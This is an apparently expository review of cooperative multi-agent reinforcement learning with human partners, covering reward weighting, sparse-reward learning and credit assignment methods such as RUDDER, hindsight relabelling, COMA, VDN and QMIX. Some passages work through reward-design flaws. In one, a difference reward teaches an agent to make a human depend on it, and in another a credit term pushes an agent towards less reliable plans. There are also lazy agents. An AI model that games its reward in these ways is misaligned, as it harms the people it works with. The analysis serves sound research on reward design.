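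For a single reward at the goal, though, the rule no longer favours a fair split. The logarithm of γᵀ is T × log γ, so adding the logarithms amounts to adding up the steps, however the two walkers divide them. In the original example the totals are 13 steps for the direct route and 11 for the switch, so the agent should help. When the human's long way takes 7 steps, both totals are 11 and the rule favours neither option. The agent starts to help when α exceeds 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, whatever the value of γ. Using logarithms thus removes the bias towards the walker who is nearer their goal. The calculation assumes that arrival times are certain. If they depend on chance, the logarithm of the average return is no longer a simple count of steps.

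Logarithms do make the choice of units less important. Recording 10 instead of 1 for the human's arrival adds the same constant to every plan in which the human arrives. Adding a constant to the rewards themselves does matter. Xu and colleagues derive the smallest α that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in games like the prisoner's dilemma:

α = (log T − log R) ÷ (log R − log S)

Here T is the reward for defecting alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation and S the reward for cooperating alone. The formula needs positive rewards, so the 0 in the version above must be changed. Adding 1 to every reward gives a threshold of α = 0.29, while adding 10 gives 0.55, although neither addition changes the original game. Mutual defection can also remain an equilibrium above this threshold, and with 1 added it remains one until α reaches 0.63.

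Xu and colleagues compared the two rules in CleanUp, a game in which seven agents earn rewards by picking apples, but apples grow only if some of the agents clean a river. Agents trained on the sum of logarithms picked about 120 apples per episode, and all seven got a similar number. Agents trained on the plain sum picked about 40, and only two of them learned to pick any. Picking 120 apples also scores higher on the plain sum, so the second group had failed to learn what that sum rewarded, and the result doesn't show that the plain sum is the wrong objective. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent received so much reward for other agents' work that it could not tell what its own actions had achieved. When they compared values of α, full weight on the others gave the worst results and 0.7 the best.

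Other designs add fairness as a separate term. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) combines a preference for fair outcomes with social value orientation, a psychological description of how much weight people give to their own and others' rewards.

Garrido-Merchán explains that bargaining theory instead measures each player's gain over a fallback, the return that player gets if cooperation fails. The natural fallback for the two walkers is the direct route. The switch leaves the agent 0.125 worse off than that route, so self-interested players would not agree to it unless the human offered something in return. The designer of an assistant usually wants it to help without getting anything in return, which is a reason to choose the weight directly rather than look for a settlement both sides would accept.

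### Partners whose goals differ

The walkers' goals are different but compatible, since both can arrive. In other tasks, the agent needs the partner's help and the partner may want something else. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) uses a gridworld with four corners that pay out only if two players occupy the same one. Each corner is worth 1 or 0 to each player, and they may value different corners. A tile in the centre pays 0.2 to a player who goes there alone. The agent sees a noisy signal of what its partner wants.

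An agent that maximizes only its own reward should pursue goals that reward it and that it can reach, either alone or because the partner wants them too. Taylor-Davies and colleagues list three mistakes: pursuing goals that give the agent no reward, pursuing joint goals the partner does not share, and settling for a solo goal when a joint one was available.

The partners in these experiments were all programs. When an agent and its partner had no valued corner in common, the agent should have gone to the centre. With every training method the researchers tried, agents sometimes went to a corner instead and waited for a partner that had no reason to come. Agents trained with PPO, a standard general-purpose learning algorithm, chose the right tile less than 30% of the time. The researchers' own method, GRILL, learns separately which goal to pursue and how to reach it. In a version of Level-Based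 Foraging with three kinds of fruit, GRILL agents pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, but they were slightly more likely than the others to miss chances to cooperate.

The agent's best choice would change if it received the sum of both rewards. Joining the partner at the partner's corner would then bring 1, while going separately to the centre would bring at most 0.4. Ignoring travel time, the agent would do better to join the partner if the partner's reward had any weight above 0.25. Waiting at a corner that only the agent values would be a mistake under either objective. The weight determines whose goals are worth pursuing, but the agent still has to predict what the partner will do.

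Partners can also fail when they would accept the same outcomes. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two cars that meet in a narrow corridor with one waiting bay. Either car could wait in the bay while the other passes, but each may expect the other to wait, and two cars running the same program may make the same choice. A common reward for clearing the corridor does not determine which car waits. Qi and colleagues have each car keep both plans open and commit to one as the other's movements reveal its choice.

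### When either arrival will do

Under the first-arrival objective, the reward is the same whether the human or the agent reaches the goal. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective to study how language models share work with a person. A model and a human each control one figure in a 5 × 5 maze, and the task ends when either figure reaches the exit. Only one figure can move per turn. On each turn, the model either moves its own figure or gives the move to the human, with or without a suggested direction. The aim is to finish in as few turns as possible, with a limit of ten.

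The researchers varied the starting positions so that the agent's route was two steps shorter, the routes were equal, or the human's was two steps shorter. They ran 480 episodes with four models, and four of the paper's authors played the human role. The models received the objective in a prompt and had no training on it as a reward, so the results show how they interpreted an instruction, not what this reward would teach them. This is how often each model gave the human the first move:

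| Model | Agent's route shorter | Routes equal | Human's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The first three models could solve almost every maze alone, and they involved the human mainly when the human was closer. Command R solved only 22% of mazes alone, and it did not involve the human more when the human had the advantage. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent that rarely involves the human can be dividing the work sensibly, while a weak agent can involve the human often because it is passing on work it cannot do.

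When the routes were equal, five moves by the human would have finished the task as quickly as five by the agent, yet the three stronger models kept the first move at least 97.5% of the time. They had some reason to, since the model could see the whole maze and the human could see only the part near their own figure. The prompt described the human only as a "teammate", so a model couldn't know that a person was waiting for a turn. After its first move, the agent was also closer to the exit, and these models mostly kept the turn when the agent was closer, so in most of these episodes the human would have had little to do except watch. When a model gave the human the first move, it always suggested a direction.

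Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, object to this kind of result. In their introductory example, an agent and a human stand on opposite sides of an obstacle that only the agent can move, and the task is to collect a coin. The agent can push the obstacle aside and take the coin, or pull it back and let the human take it. Either way the task reward is 1, but only the second gives the human anything to do. Their remedy is to add a term for the human's own goals:

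agent's objective = task return + α × human's return

They tested this in Honor of Kings, a five-against-five battle game, with one human and four agents on the same team. They first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high personal score received more votes than winning. They built the human's return from the four most popular personal goals: a high score, taking part in the action, memorable moments and collecting resources.

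Adding this return directly worked badly. In simulated matches, the agents followed the human model around for the whole game, and the team won far less often. Gao and colleagues blame the fact that the agents received reward for things the human would have achieved anyway. They therefore estimated how well the human would do from each situation with the original agents, and defined the human gain as

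gain = human's expected return after the agent's action − estimated return with the original agents

The agents then learned from how far each gain exceeded the average positive gain. This resembles a difference reward, which compares the team's result with what would have happened without one partner's contribution.

The mathematics does not fully explain the improvement, which probably came from steadier learning with limited data. In theory, the two methods have the same objective. Both subtracted quantities depend on the situation but not on the agent's next action, so subtracting them does not change the average direction of learning. In the switch example, subtracting the human's 0.387 from both routes leaves the threshold at 0.61.

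The same 30 players then played 20 matches each with the original agents and the retrained ones, without knowing which was which. Half of the participants ranked in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%.

| Result | Top 1%: original → retrained | Top 30%: original → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% → 46.7% | 34% → 30% |
| Personal score | 8.86 → 10.28 | 7.44 → 9.10 |
| Memorable moments | 0.53 → 0.87 | 0.37 → 0.75 |
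| Participation rate | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 → 6.28 | 4.98 → 5.8 |

Players won slightly less often with the retrained agents but did better on all four personal goals and preferred those agents overall. The drop in wins is small enough to be chance in a test this size, although a slight drop also appeared over 10,000 simulated matches per agent.

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a smaller observation from Overcooked that supports the same conclusion. People playing with an AI cook tended to deliver the finished dishes themselves and leave the onions to the agent, with no visible effect on the team's performance. They may have enjoyed finishing the job, or the agent may have reached the onions first.

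The case for first arrival is strongest when the person wants only the result. Someone who needs a form filed or a leak stopped gains nothing from a token share of the work, and every turn the agent gives them takes time they could spend elsewhere. Gao and colleagues' evidence comes from a game, which people play for its own sake, so it cannot show that people want to take part in every task. It does show that a designer who counts only the team's result can miss most of what the person wanted. The maze results do not contradict this, because they measure the pair's efficiency, not the human's satisfaction. Li and colleagues, who ran the maze study, also warn against using their findings to justify reducing human decision-making in consequential settings.

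A designer can allow for both by giving a reward of 1 for the first arrival, plus a bonus b if the human arrives first. When the routes are equally long, any positive bonus makes it better to let the human finish, provided the human can find the way. With γ = 0.9, the agent should accept one step of delay if b is above 0.11 and two steps if it is above 0.23. In the switch-and-door example, where the human arrives through the opened door one step later than the agent could have arrived alone, a bonus of 0.12 is enough to make the agent go to the switch. A much larger bonus would make the agent wait near its goal while a slow or reluctant human made their way to theirs.

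## Learning from a reward that comes at the end

An agent rewarded only at the goal has to reach the goal at least once before it has any reward to learn from. It then has to work out which of its earlier steps led there, a problem called temporal credit assignment. A method that helps with one of these problems can be useless for the other.

### Finding the goal by chance

Suppose a task requires five particular moves in a row, with five options for each move. An agent choosing at random gets all five right, on average, once in 5⁵ = 3,125 tries. If its partner must also make five particular moves and chooses at random too, both succeed on the same try once in 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. If the partner is a person who already knows their moves, the odds return to one in 3,125, so the agent is much more likely to reach the goal with a competent person than with a second beginner.

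Real tasks are usually easier than this because many sequences of moves succeed. A walker whose goal is three squares up and two to the right can make the five moves in any of ten orders. If it chooses at random among the four directions and waiting, it arrives in five steps about once in 313 tries, and two such walkers both arrive about once in 98,000. Extra time also helps, because a walker can undo a wrong turn. Fewer sequences succeed in tasks like Push-Box, where both partners must push the same way on the same step.

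### Working out which steps mattered

One-step value learning, such as Q-learning, revises its estimated returns after every step. It moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

reward + γ × estimate for the next step

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the two walkers in the switch-and-door example get a reward of 1 when both have arrived. On the switch route, the agent reaches the switch on step 2 and the reward comes on step 6. If the learner replaces each old estimate completely and the walkers repeat the same route, the first success changes only the estimate for step 6, which becomes 1. The second success raises the estimate for step 5 to 0.9. The estimate for step 2 stays at 0 until the fifth success, when it becomes 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

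Learners usually move an estimate only part of the way, since any one outcome could be luck. If they move it 10% of the way each time, the estimate for the switch after five successes is a hundred-thousandth of its final value. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates this kind of learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay. A learner can instead wait until the episode ends and average the full returns that followed each action. This avoids the slow spread, but the averages are noisy because each return also depends on everything else that happened in the episode.

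Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, the learner makes every action it took in an episode more likely, in proportion to the return. A return of 0 produces no adjustment, so a thousand failures leave the policy unchanged. After a success, pointless actions become more likely along with useful ones, and the learner can tell them apart only by comparing many episodes. If one episode in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 episodes will produce about ten successes, give or take three. An action that raises the chance of success by a fifth would add only two more, too few to distinguish from chance.

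A partner adds to this noise. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) splits the learning signal into the agent's own contribution and everyone else's. If the human's part varies as much as the agent's, the total variance is twice that of the agent's part alone when the two are independent, and up to four times when they rise and fall together.

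Discounting is only a crude guide to which steps mattered. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting gives a stronger signal to actions closer in time to the reward, whether or not they contributed to it. In the example, the agent's last step gets a stronger signal than its step onto the switch.

### Spreading the return over the episode

Arjona-Medina and colleagues move the reward to the steps that made success more likely. They train a network on finished episodes to predict the final return from the episode so far, then replace the reward on each step with the change in that prediction.

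Suppose the walkers get a reward of 1 if both arrive by step 7, with no discounting. With some invented predictions, the calculation looks like this:

| After step | Start | 1 | 2 (switch) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| New reward | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The new rewards RUDDER assigns still add up to 1. Each episode keeps its original total, so the best policy stays the same. In the ideal case, the learner can judge an action by the reward that immediately follows it. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than standard value learning, and it also improved scores on Atari games.

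The network could predict accurately and still credit the wrong step. The door is still open at the end of the episode, so the network could predict success only then and give the switch no credit. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes two features of RUDDER that discourage this. The network receives the change in the state at each step, so the door's opening appears in its input only when it happens, and training penalises poor predictions throughout the episode.

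Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *RREDCoT* (2026) spreads a final reward over stretches of reasoning, and *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) spreads it over conversation turns. According to *RREDCoT*, several related methods don't keep the total reward fixed and therefore change which policy is best.

Spreading the return doesn't help an agent find the goal. If every episode so far has returned 0, the network predicts 0 everywhere and there is nothing to spread.

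Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 method, called TAR², divides the return among the agents as well as the steps:

agent's extra reward on a step = final return × step's share × agent's share of that step

The steps' shares add up to 1 over the episode, and the agents' shares add up to 1 on each step. If the step onto the switch gets half of a return of 1, and the agent gets 90% of that half, the agent's extra reward is 0.45.

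Kapoor and colleagues add this to the original reward and argue that the best policy stays the same, because the extra reward is the change in a potential, a number assigned to each state. Their argument assumes γ = 1 and uses the credit the agent has received so far as the potential. That credit depends on how the episode ends, so the same state can have different potentials in successful and failed episodes. The standard theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a single potential for each state.

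The gap can change what the agent should do. In an episode that returns 1, the agent receives that 1 plus its own share of the credit. A plan that always succeeds and gives the agent a share of 0.3 is worth 1.3 to the agent. A plan that succeeds nine times in ten and gives it a share of 0.8 is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. The agent would choose the less reliable plan because that plan gives it more of the credit.

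Even so, in a simulated battle between five marines and six, the method did better than every alternative except a hand-designed dense reward. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version on three football tasks and three battles, where it beat four other ways of spreading the return. In all these tests, however, the final reward was a dense reward added up along the way and given at the end. A losing team could still get something for the damage it had done, so the results are weak evidence about tasks where failure gets no reward.

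Spreading the return over steps can work with a human partner because it requires no assumption about why the person acted. But the network that spreads the return needs many finished episodes, and if it was trained on one person's habits, it may credit the wrong steps when someone else takes over.

### Treating a failure as a success at another goal

An agent can learn from failures if its policy takes the goal as an input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced hindsight relabelling, in which the program stores each episode twice. It keeps the original goal in one copy, and in the other it replaces that goal with what the agent had achieved by the end and recalculates the rewards. The second copy always contains a success, so the agent gets practice at reaching a goal even when it misses the original one.

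Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated relabelling on a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Every action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target. A standard learner could solve the task with up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 rows. With relabelling, the same learner solved it with 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵ rows. Relabelling also let a simulated robot arm learn to push, slide and pick up objects from only a success-or-failure reward.

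Relabelling is less useful when the real goal is far from anything the agent reaches by chance. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the agent then learns only from unsuccessful attempts, which may teach it little about reaching that goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds. A human partner who knows the goal breaks this assumption. Suppose the human and the agent are carrying a table from the hall to the room on the left. The human pulls left, the agent mistakenly pulls right, and the table stays in the hall. After the hall is relabelled as the goal, pulling right looks like a good way to keep the table there. But if the hall had been the goal, the human wouldn't have pulled left, and the agent would have dragged the table out of the hall.

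*ARCHER* (2018) raises a similar objection about the agent, which might have acted differently with another goal. It compensates by changing the rewards on relabelled steps, but this doesn't show what the human would have done. Relabelling is safer when the human's behaviour doesn't depend on the goal being changed. In the switch-and-door example, the human heads for the same place wherever the agent is going, so the program can relabel the agent's destination but not the human's.

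An unpredictable partner can bias relabelling even if the partner knows nothing about the goal. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that relabelling introduces no bias when the outcome of every action is certain and every target is reachable. When outcomes depend on chance, it can overrate actions that reached a target by luck. In their example, one action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling counts the action as a good way to get there, so the agent learns to choose it every time. Similarly, if the agent waits and a person happens to bring a hammer, relabelling makes waiting look like a reliable way to get one.

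*USHER* (2022) corrects this bias by giving stored steps different weights, which raised success rates in several environments with random outcomes. Reweighting can't supply human responses that aren't in the data, so the problem with the table remains.

### Goal-reaching in teams

Contrastive goal-reaching also learns from whatever the agent achieves. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. Training moves the list for an action closer to the lists for states that later followed it, and further from the lists for randomly chosen states. A shorter distance between an action's list and a goal's list indicates that the action is more likely to lead to that goal, so the policy favours actions whose lists are close to the goal's. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) showed that one agent could explore this way while pursuing a single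 difficult goal from the start, with no easier goals along the way.

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* extends the method to teams, under the name ICRL. The agents share one policy network, but each chooses actions from its own observations. In the main test, they fought five simulated StarCraft battles with the goal of reducing the enemies' total health to zero. The researchers compared ICRL with two standard policy-gradient methods, IPPO and MAPPO, which received 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. These are the highest average win rates each method reached during training:

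| Battle | ICRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 marines against 8 | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |

In the battle with stalkers and zealots on both sides, two methods designed for sparse rewards, MASER and LAGMA, won 1% and 0% of games. Adding random noise or a bonus for varied actions to MAPPO produced no wins. ICRL's advantage was smaller in battles with randomised units and positions, where MAPPO did better on average with five units per team and ICRL did better with ten.

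The researchers also split control of simulated robots among several agents, which had to move the robot to a chosen position. With a four-legged robot, ICRL spent 271 of 1,000 steps at the target, compared with 7 for IPPO and 235 for a single contrastive learner controlling the whole body. With a two-legged runner, ICRL and the single learner both spent about 902 steps there, and IPPO spent none. All the methods did poorly with a humanoid, where even ICRL averaged only about 3 steps. In a game of tag where a team chases a faster opponent, ICRL scored about 29% more than IPPO with three chasers and three times as much with six.

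Relabelling alone doesn't explain these results. In the stalker-and-zealot battle, ICRL won 82% of the time after 8 million steps, while agents using ordinary hindsight relabelling never won. Replacing ICRL's two networks with a single one reduced its win rate to 31%.

In the training the researchers describe, ICRL agents began changing their tactics before they had won. They first fled to the edge of the map, then learned to stand still and shoot. By 2 million steps they had tried several strategies without winning, and by 4 million they were retreating between shots and concentrating fire on one enemy. IPPO agents kept acting more or less at random. Some ICRL runs must have won earlier, since the average win rate in a separate comparison was already 8% after 1 million steps.

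The proposed explanation comes from a study of single agents, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025). At first, the networks assign similar numbers to every state, so many states look like the goal and attract the agent. When the agent explores an area without finding the goal, training makes the states there look less like the goal, and the agent moves on. Once the agent finds the goal, training makes the states along the successful route look more like the goal, so the agent can find its way back. Bastankhah and colleagues saw the same pattern in a version that used tables instead of neural networks. The team study suggests that the same process may drive its agents but doesn't test this directly.

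The choice of goal may have helped too. The agents learn from each relabelled battle how to reach some level of enemy health, so they learn more about winning from a loss that leaves the enemy at 20% health than from one that leaves it at 90%. The policy-gradient methods received a reward of 0 for both losses. ICRL did even better when the goal was a full description of the battlefield, but that description also included the enemies' health.

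All the partners were programs learning together. If the goal is always the same, a human who knows it causes less trouble here than in ordinary relabelling, because the recorded moves come from someone pursuing that goal. Training time is a bigger obstacle, since 8 million steps at one step per second would take 93 days without a break. Most of the training would therefore need a model of the human.

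### Starting near the goal

A curriculum makes early success more likely by starting with easier versions of the task. In the example with five moves each, the partners could start one move from the goal, where both would reach it by chance about once in 25 tries. After learning that move, they start two moves away and again have only one new move each to find. Finding all five moves this way takes about 125 tries, plus the practice needed to learn each move, instead of 9.8 million.

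Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, automate this process. When the agents master a practice task, the program creates new tasks slightly beyond it, and it adds agents as training goes on. In Lock-and-Return, agents must lock boxes and return to where they started. With two agents and two boxes, the method succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 5% for an earlier curriculum that also worked outwards from the goal and under 1% for tasks chosen at random.

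The new tasks have to be close to ones the agents have already mastered. When Chen and colleagues created new tasks from ones the agents could complete only sometimes, the curriculum filled with impossible tasks and training failed. Lin and colleagues vary the difficulty of practice tasks separately for each agent. They aim for tasks that the team completes about half the time, although their printed formula gives those tasks the lowest score, presumably by mistake.

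Practice that starts near the goal can leave out the step where one partner helps the other. If the agent always starts beyond the switch with the door open, it learns to walk to its goal but not to open the door. Some practice tasks must therefore start with the door shut and the switch within reach.

A curriculum avoids the guesswork of relabelling because the human takes part in each practice task. However, someone has to put the person and the surroundings back in position each time, and Chen and colleagues' agents needed 180 million steps to learn Lock-and-Return with two boxes. Their program also stops checking a task once the agents have mastered it, which is reasonable when all the partners are programs that keep improving. But a person may get tired, change their approach or hand over to someone else, and the pair may then fail at a task the program still lists as mastered.

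## Dividing credit between the human and the agent

A common reward measures how well the pair did, but not what each partner contributed. Suppose the human and the agent both get a reward of 1 if a box reaches the far side of a room, and 0 otherwise. If the human carries the box across while the agent stands still, the agent still gets 1. If the agent clears the path perfectly but the human drops the box, the agent gets 0. These errors can average out over many episodes, but they slow learning, and the agent may learn to do very little.

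### Free-riding and lazy agents

In economics, a team member free-rides when doing more would raise the team's result but lower the member's own payoff. This happens because the member bears the whole cost of the extra effort but gets only a share of the benefit. In the model used by *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for agents with partly conflicting interests, each member works until the cost of a little more effort equals its share of what that effort adds. If two members split the output equally, neither will make an effort that costs 0.6 and adds 1 to the output, because the member making it would get only 0.5 back.

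A trained agent that receives the full common reward and no penalty for effort cannot gain by free-riding, since anything that raises the team's return raises its own by the same amount. Researchers call such an agent lazy if it could raise the team's return by doing more but hasn't learned to. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) attributes laziness to agents being rewarded for others' good behaviour even when they behave badly themselves.

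*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes another cause. When one player learns something useful first, the other player's clumsy attempts lower the team's reward, so the second player learns to keep out of the way. For example, if a two-player football team is rewarded for each goal, the weaker shooter learns not to shoot. An agent learning beside a competent person starts out as the weaker player, so it may learn to keep out of the way too.

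### Difference rewards and Shapley values

A difference reward is the team's result minus the result had one partner done nothing:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(the same actions, with partner i's replaced by a default action)

Here G is the team's result. If the human carries the box alone, the agent's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent no longer earns anything by standing still.

The results look odd when both partners reach a goal. With staying away from the goal as the default, each partner gets:

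| Rule for the team's reward of 1 | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Both must arrive | 1 | ½ |
| One arrival is enough | 0 | ½ |

Suppose the team earns a reward of 1 at the goal. If both partners must arrive, removing either one loses the whole reward, so each partner's difference reward is 1 and the two add up to 2. If one arrival is enough and both partners arrive, removing either one leaves the reward unchanged, so both difference rewards are 0.

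A partner's Shapley value is the average of what that partner adds to the team's result when partners join one at a time, taken over every possible order. These values always add up to the team's result. If both the human and the agent must reach the goal to earn a reward of 1, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 1. If only one has to reach it, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each partner joins first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½ under both rules.

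Shapley values can be a poor reward for training, even though they are a natural way to divide a prize. Suppose one arrival is enough to earn the prize, the human is certain to arrive, and the agent could fetch a tool worth an extra 0.3 to the team instead of going to the goal. The agent's difference reward is 0.3 for fetching the tool and 0 for going to the goal. Its Shapley value is 0.3 for fetching the tool and 0.5 for going to the goal, so an agent trained on Shapley values would go to the goal instead of fetching the tool.

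Difference rewards give the agent no credit for clearing the path if the human then drops the box. The team gets 0 with or without the agent's work, so the difference is also 0. To reward that work, the program has to estimate how much the work raised the chance of success. If clearing the path raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent should get 0.3 even when the human drops the box.

### When the subtraction changes the best policy

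*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) explains why a difference reward keeps the agent working for the team. The subtracted term depends on the partner's action and the default, but not on the agent's own choice, so it doesn't change the agent's best response. In the switch-and-door example, when both walkers must arrive, the switch route is worth 0.531 and the direct route 0.387. If the default is standing still, the agent never arrives, so the subtracted term is 0 and the scores stay the same. If the default is the direct route, the subtracted term is 0.387 and the scores become 0.144 and 0, so the switch route still leads by 0.144.

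This argument fails if the human reacts to the agent and the program ignores the reaction. Suppose the team's reward is 1 when the human arrives, discounted by γ = 0.9 per step. Left alone, the human arrives on step 5, which is worth 0.590. The agent could instead lead them to a locked door and unlock it, so that they arrive on step 7, worth 0.478. If the program deletes the agent from the recording but keeps the human's recorded moves, the human walks into the locked door and never arrives. The agent then gets 0.478 − 0 = 0.478 for leading the human to the door and 0.590 − 0.590 = 0 for leaving them alone, so it learns to make the human depend on it even though this delays them. A correct comparison would let the human choose a route again without the agent. The subtracted term would then be 0.590 in both cases, and the agent would get −0.112 for leading the human to the door and 0 for leaving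 them alone.

Foerster and colleagues' formula for difference rewards compares the rewards on a single step. When the reward comes only at the goal, neither stepping on the switch nor waiting brings any reward on that step, so the comparison has to use expected returns instead.

### COMA: comparing with the agent's other actions

Foerster and colleagues' own method, COMA, makes that comparison with a critic, a network that estimates the expected return from the current state and all the players' actions. The critic can use information that the agents lack, because the program needs it only during training. COMA scores the agent's action as

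advantage = Q(agent's action, partner's action) − average of Q over the agent's possible actions

The average uses the agent's current action probabilities and keeps the partner's action fixed. It replaces a default action, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. If the agent takes the switch route 30% of the time, the average is 0.3 × 0.531 + 0.7 × 0.387 = 0.431. The switch route scores 0.101 and the direct route −0.043, so training makes the switch route more likely.

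Subtracting this average reduces noise, and Foerster and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the expected direction of learning. The agent's action probabilities always sum to 1, so the adjustments due to the subtracted term cancel on average.

They tested COMA on StarCraft battles in which each agent controlled one unit and saw only nearby units. These are the average percentages of games won:

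| Units on each side | COMA | Same kind of critic, ordinary baseline | Better of two independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 |

Comparing each agent's action with its alternatives by itself added 4 to 10 percentage points (middle column). In three of the four battles, the shared critic contributed more of the gain over independent learning. The agents also received rewards for damage throughout each battle, so the results are weak evidence about a reward given only at the end.

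The critic needs accurate estimates of the value of the alternative actions. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that COMA's average is accurate only if the agent has tried each action often enough in each state. If the agent has hardly ever stepped on the switch, the estimated value of doing so will be poor.

### VDN and QMIX: splitting the value

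Sunehag and colleagues' method, VDN, divides the estimated return itself:

Q_total = Q_agent + Q_partner

Each player's part of the team value depends only on what that player has observed and done. Training compares the sum of the parts with the team's return and uses the difference to correct both parts. Each player then chooses the action with the highest value in its own part. In two-player tests, this worked better than independent learning or a single learner controlling both players.

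A sum of separate values for each player is accurate only if the value of one player's action doesn't depend on what the partner does. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) give an example where this fails in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two players each choose A or B. They get 0 if both choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B. Switching from A to B adds 1 if the partner chose A and 7 if the partner chose B, so no sum fits all four results.

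Their method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a network in which raising either part can never lower the total. QMIX can represent this game because B is the better choice whatever the partner does. It cannot represent the game exactly if two As are worth 2, because each player's best choice is then to match the partner. *COSAC* (2026), a method for teams whose members act in turn, tests the same problem with an XOR game, in which the players succeed only if their choices differ, so neither choice looks better on its own.

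### A door that needs two people

Suppose a heavy door opens only if the agent and its partner both push, and the agent could take a less useful route alone. The team's reward is:

| Agent's choice | Partner pushes | Partner doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 0 |
| Go alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the partner pushes 30% of the time early in training, pushing earns the agent 0.3 on average and going alone earns 0.4, so the agent learns to go alone. If the partner is learning too, the pair can stay in this worse equilibrium, because the partner gains nothing by pushing alone.

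Better credit assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the agent has already judged its own contribution correctly given how the partner behaves now. A difference reward subtracts the same amount from both choices, so their ranking doesn't change. Under COMA, an agent that chooses each option half the time gets an advantage of 0.3 for pushing when the partner pushes and −0.2 when the partner doesn't. Since the partner pushes 30% of the time, the average is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.05, and pushing becomes less likely. The best-fitting sum in VDN also rates pushing 0.1 below going alone. QMIX can't represent the table exactly, because the agent's best action depends on what the partner does.

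Some methods use optimism to escape. *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (2023) values each action as if the partner will cooperate, which makes pushing worth 1. Rashid and colleagues describe gentler versions. Hysteretic Q-learning lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them, and lenient learning ignores many disappointing results early in training but fewer later. If an agent lowers its estimates half as fast as it raises them, the value of pushing settles where

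0.3 × (1 − Q) = 0.7 × 0.5 × Q

This gives Q = 0.46, enough to keep the agent pushing.

Optimism makes sense if the partner is likely to improve. With a person who will never push more than 30% of the time, the team loses 0.1 per attempt by being optimistic. But if ten attempts teach the person to push 90% of the time, the team loses 1 in total over those ten and gains 0.5 on every later attempt, so two more attempts make up the loss.

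### What changes when the partner is a person

Training can adjust the agent but not the person, so only the agent's share of the credit affects learning. If the person's policy is fixed, the common reward already ranks the agent's policies correctly, and dividing the credit only reduces noise. VDN and QMIX can correct their estimates of the person's contribution, but this doesn't change what the person does. Both methods also estimate future returns as if every player will choose the highest-value action. The agent can therefore estimate the value of walking to the heavy door at nearly 1, even if the person pushes only 30% of the time.

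"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. A person standing still may be waiting for the agent, thinking or blocking the doorway. If an agent's default is to stand still in a narrow corridor, it can get credit just for moving out of the person's way. Comparing against a scene without the agent is cleaner, but the program then has to predict what the person would have done alone.

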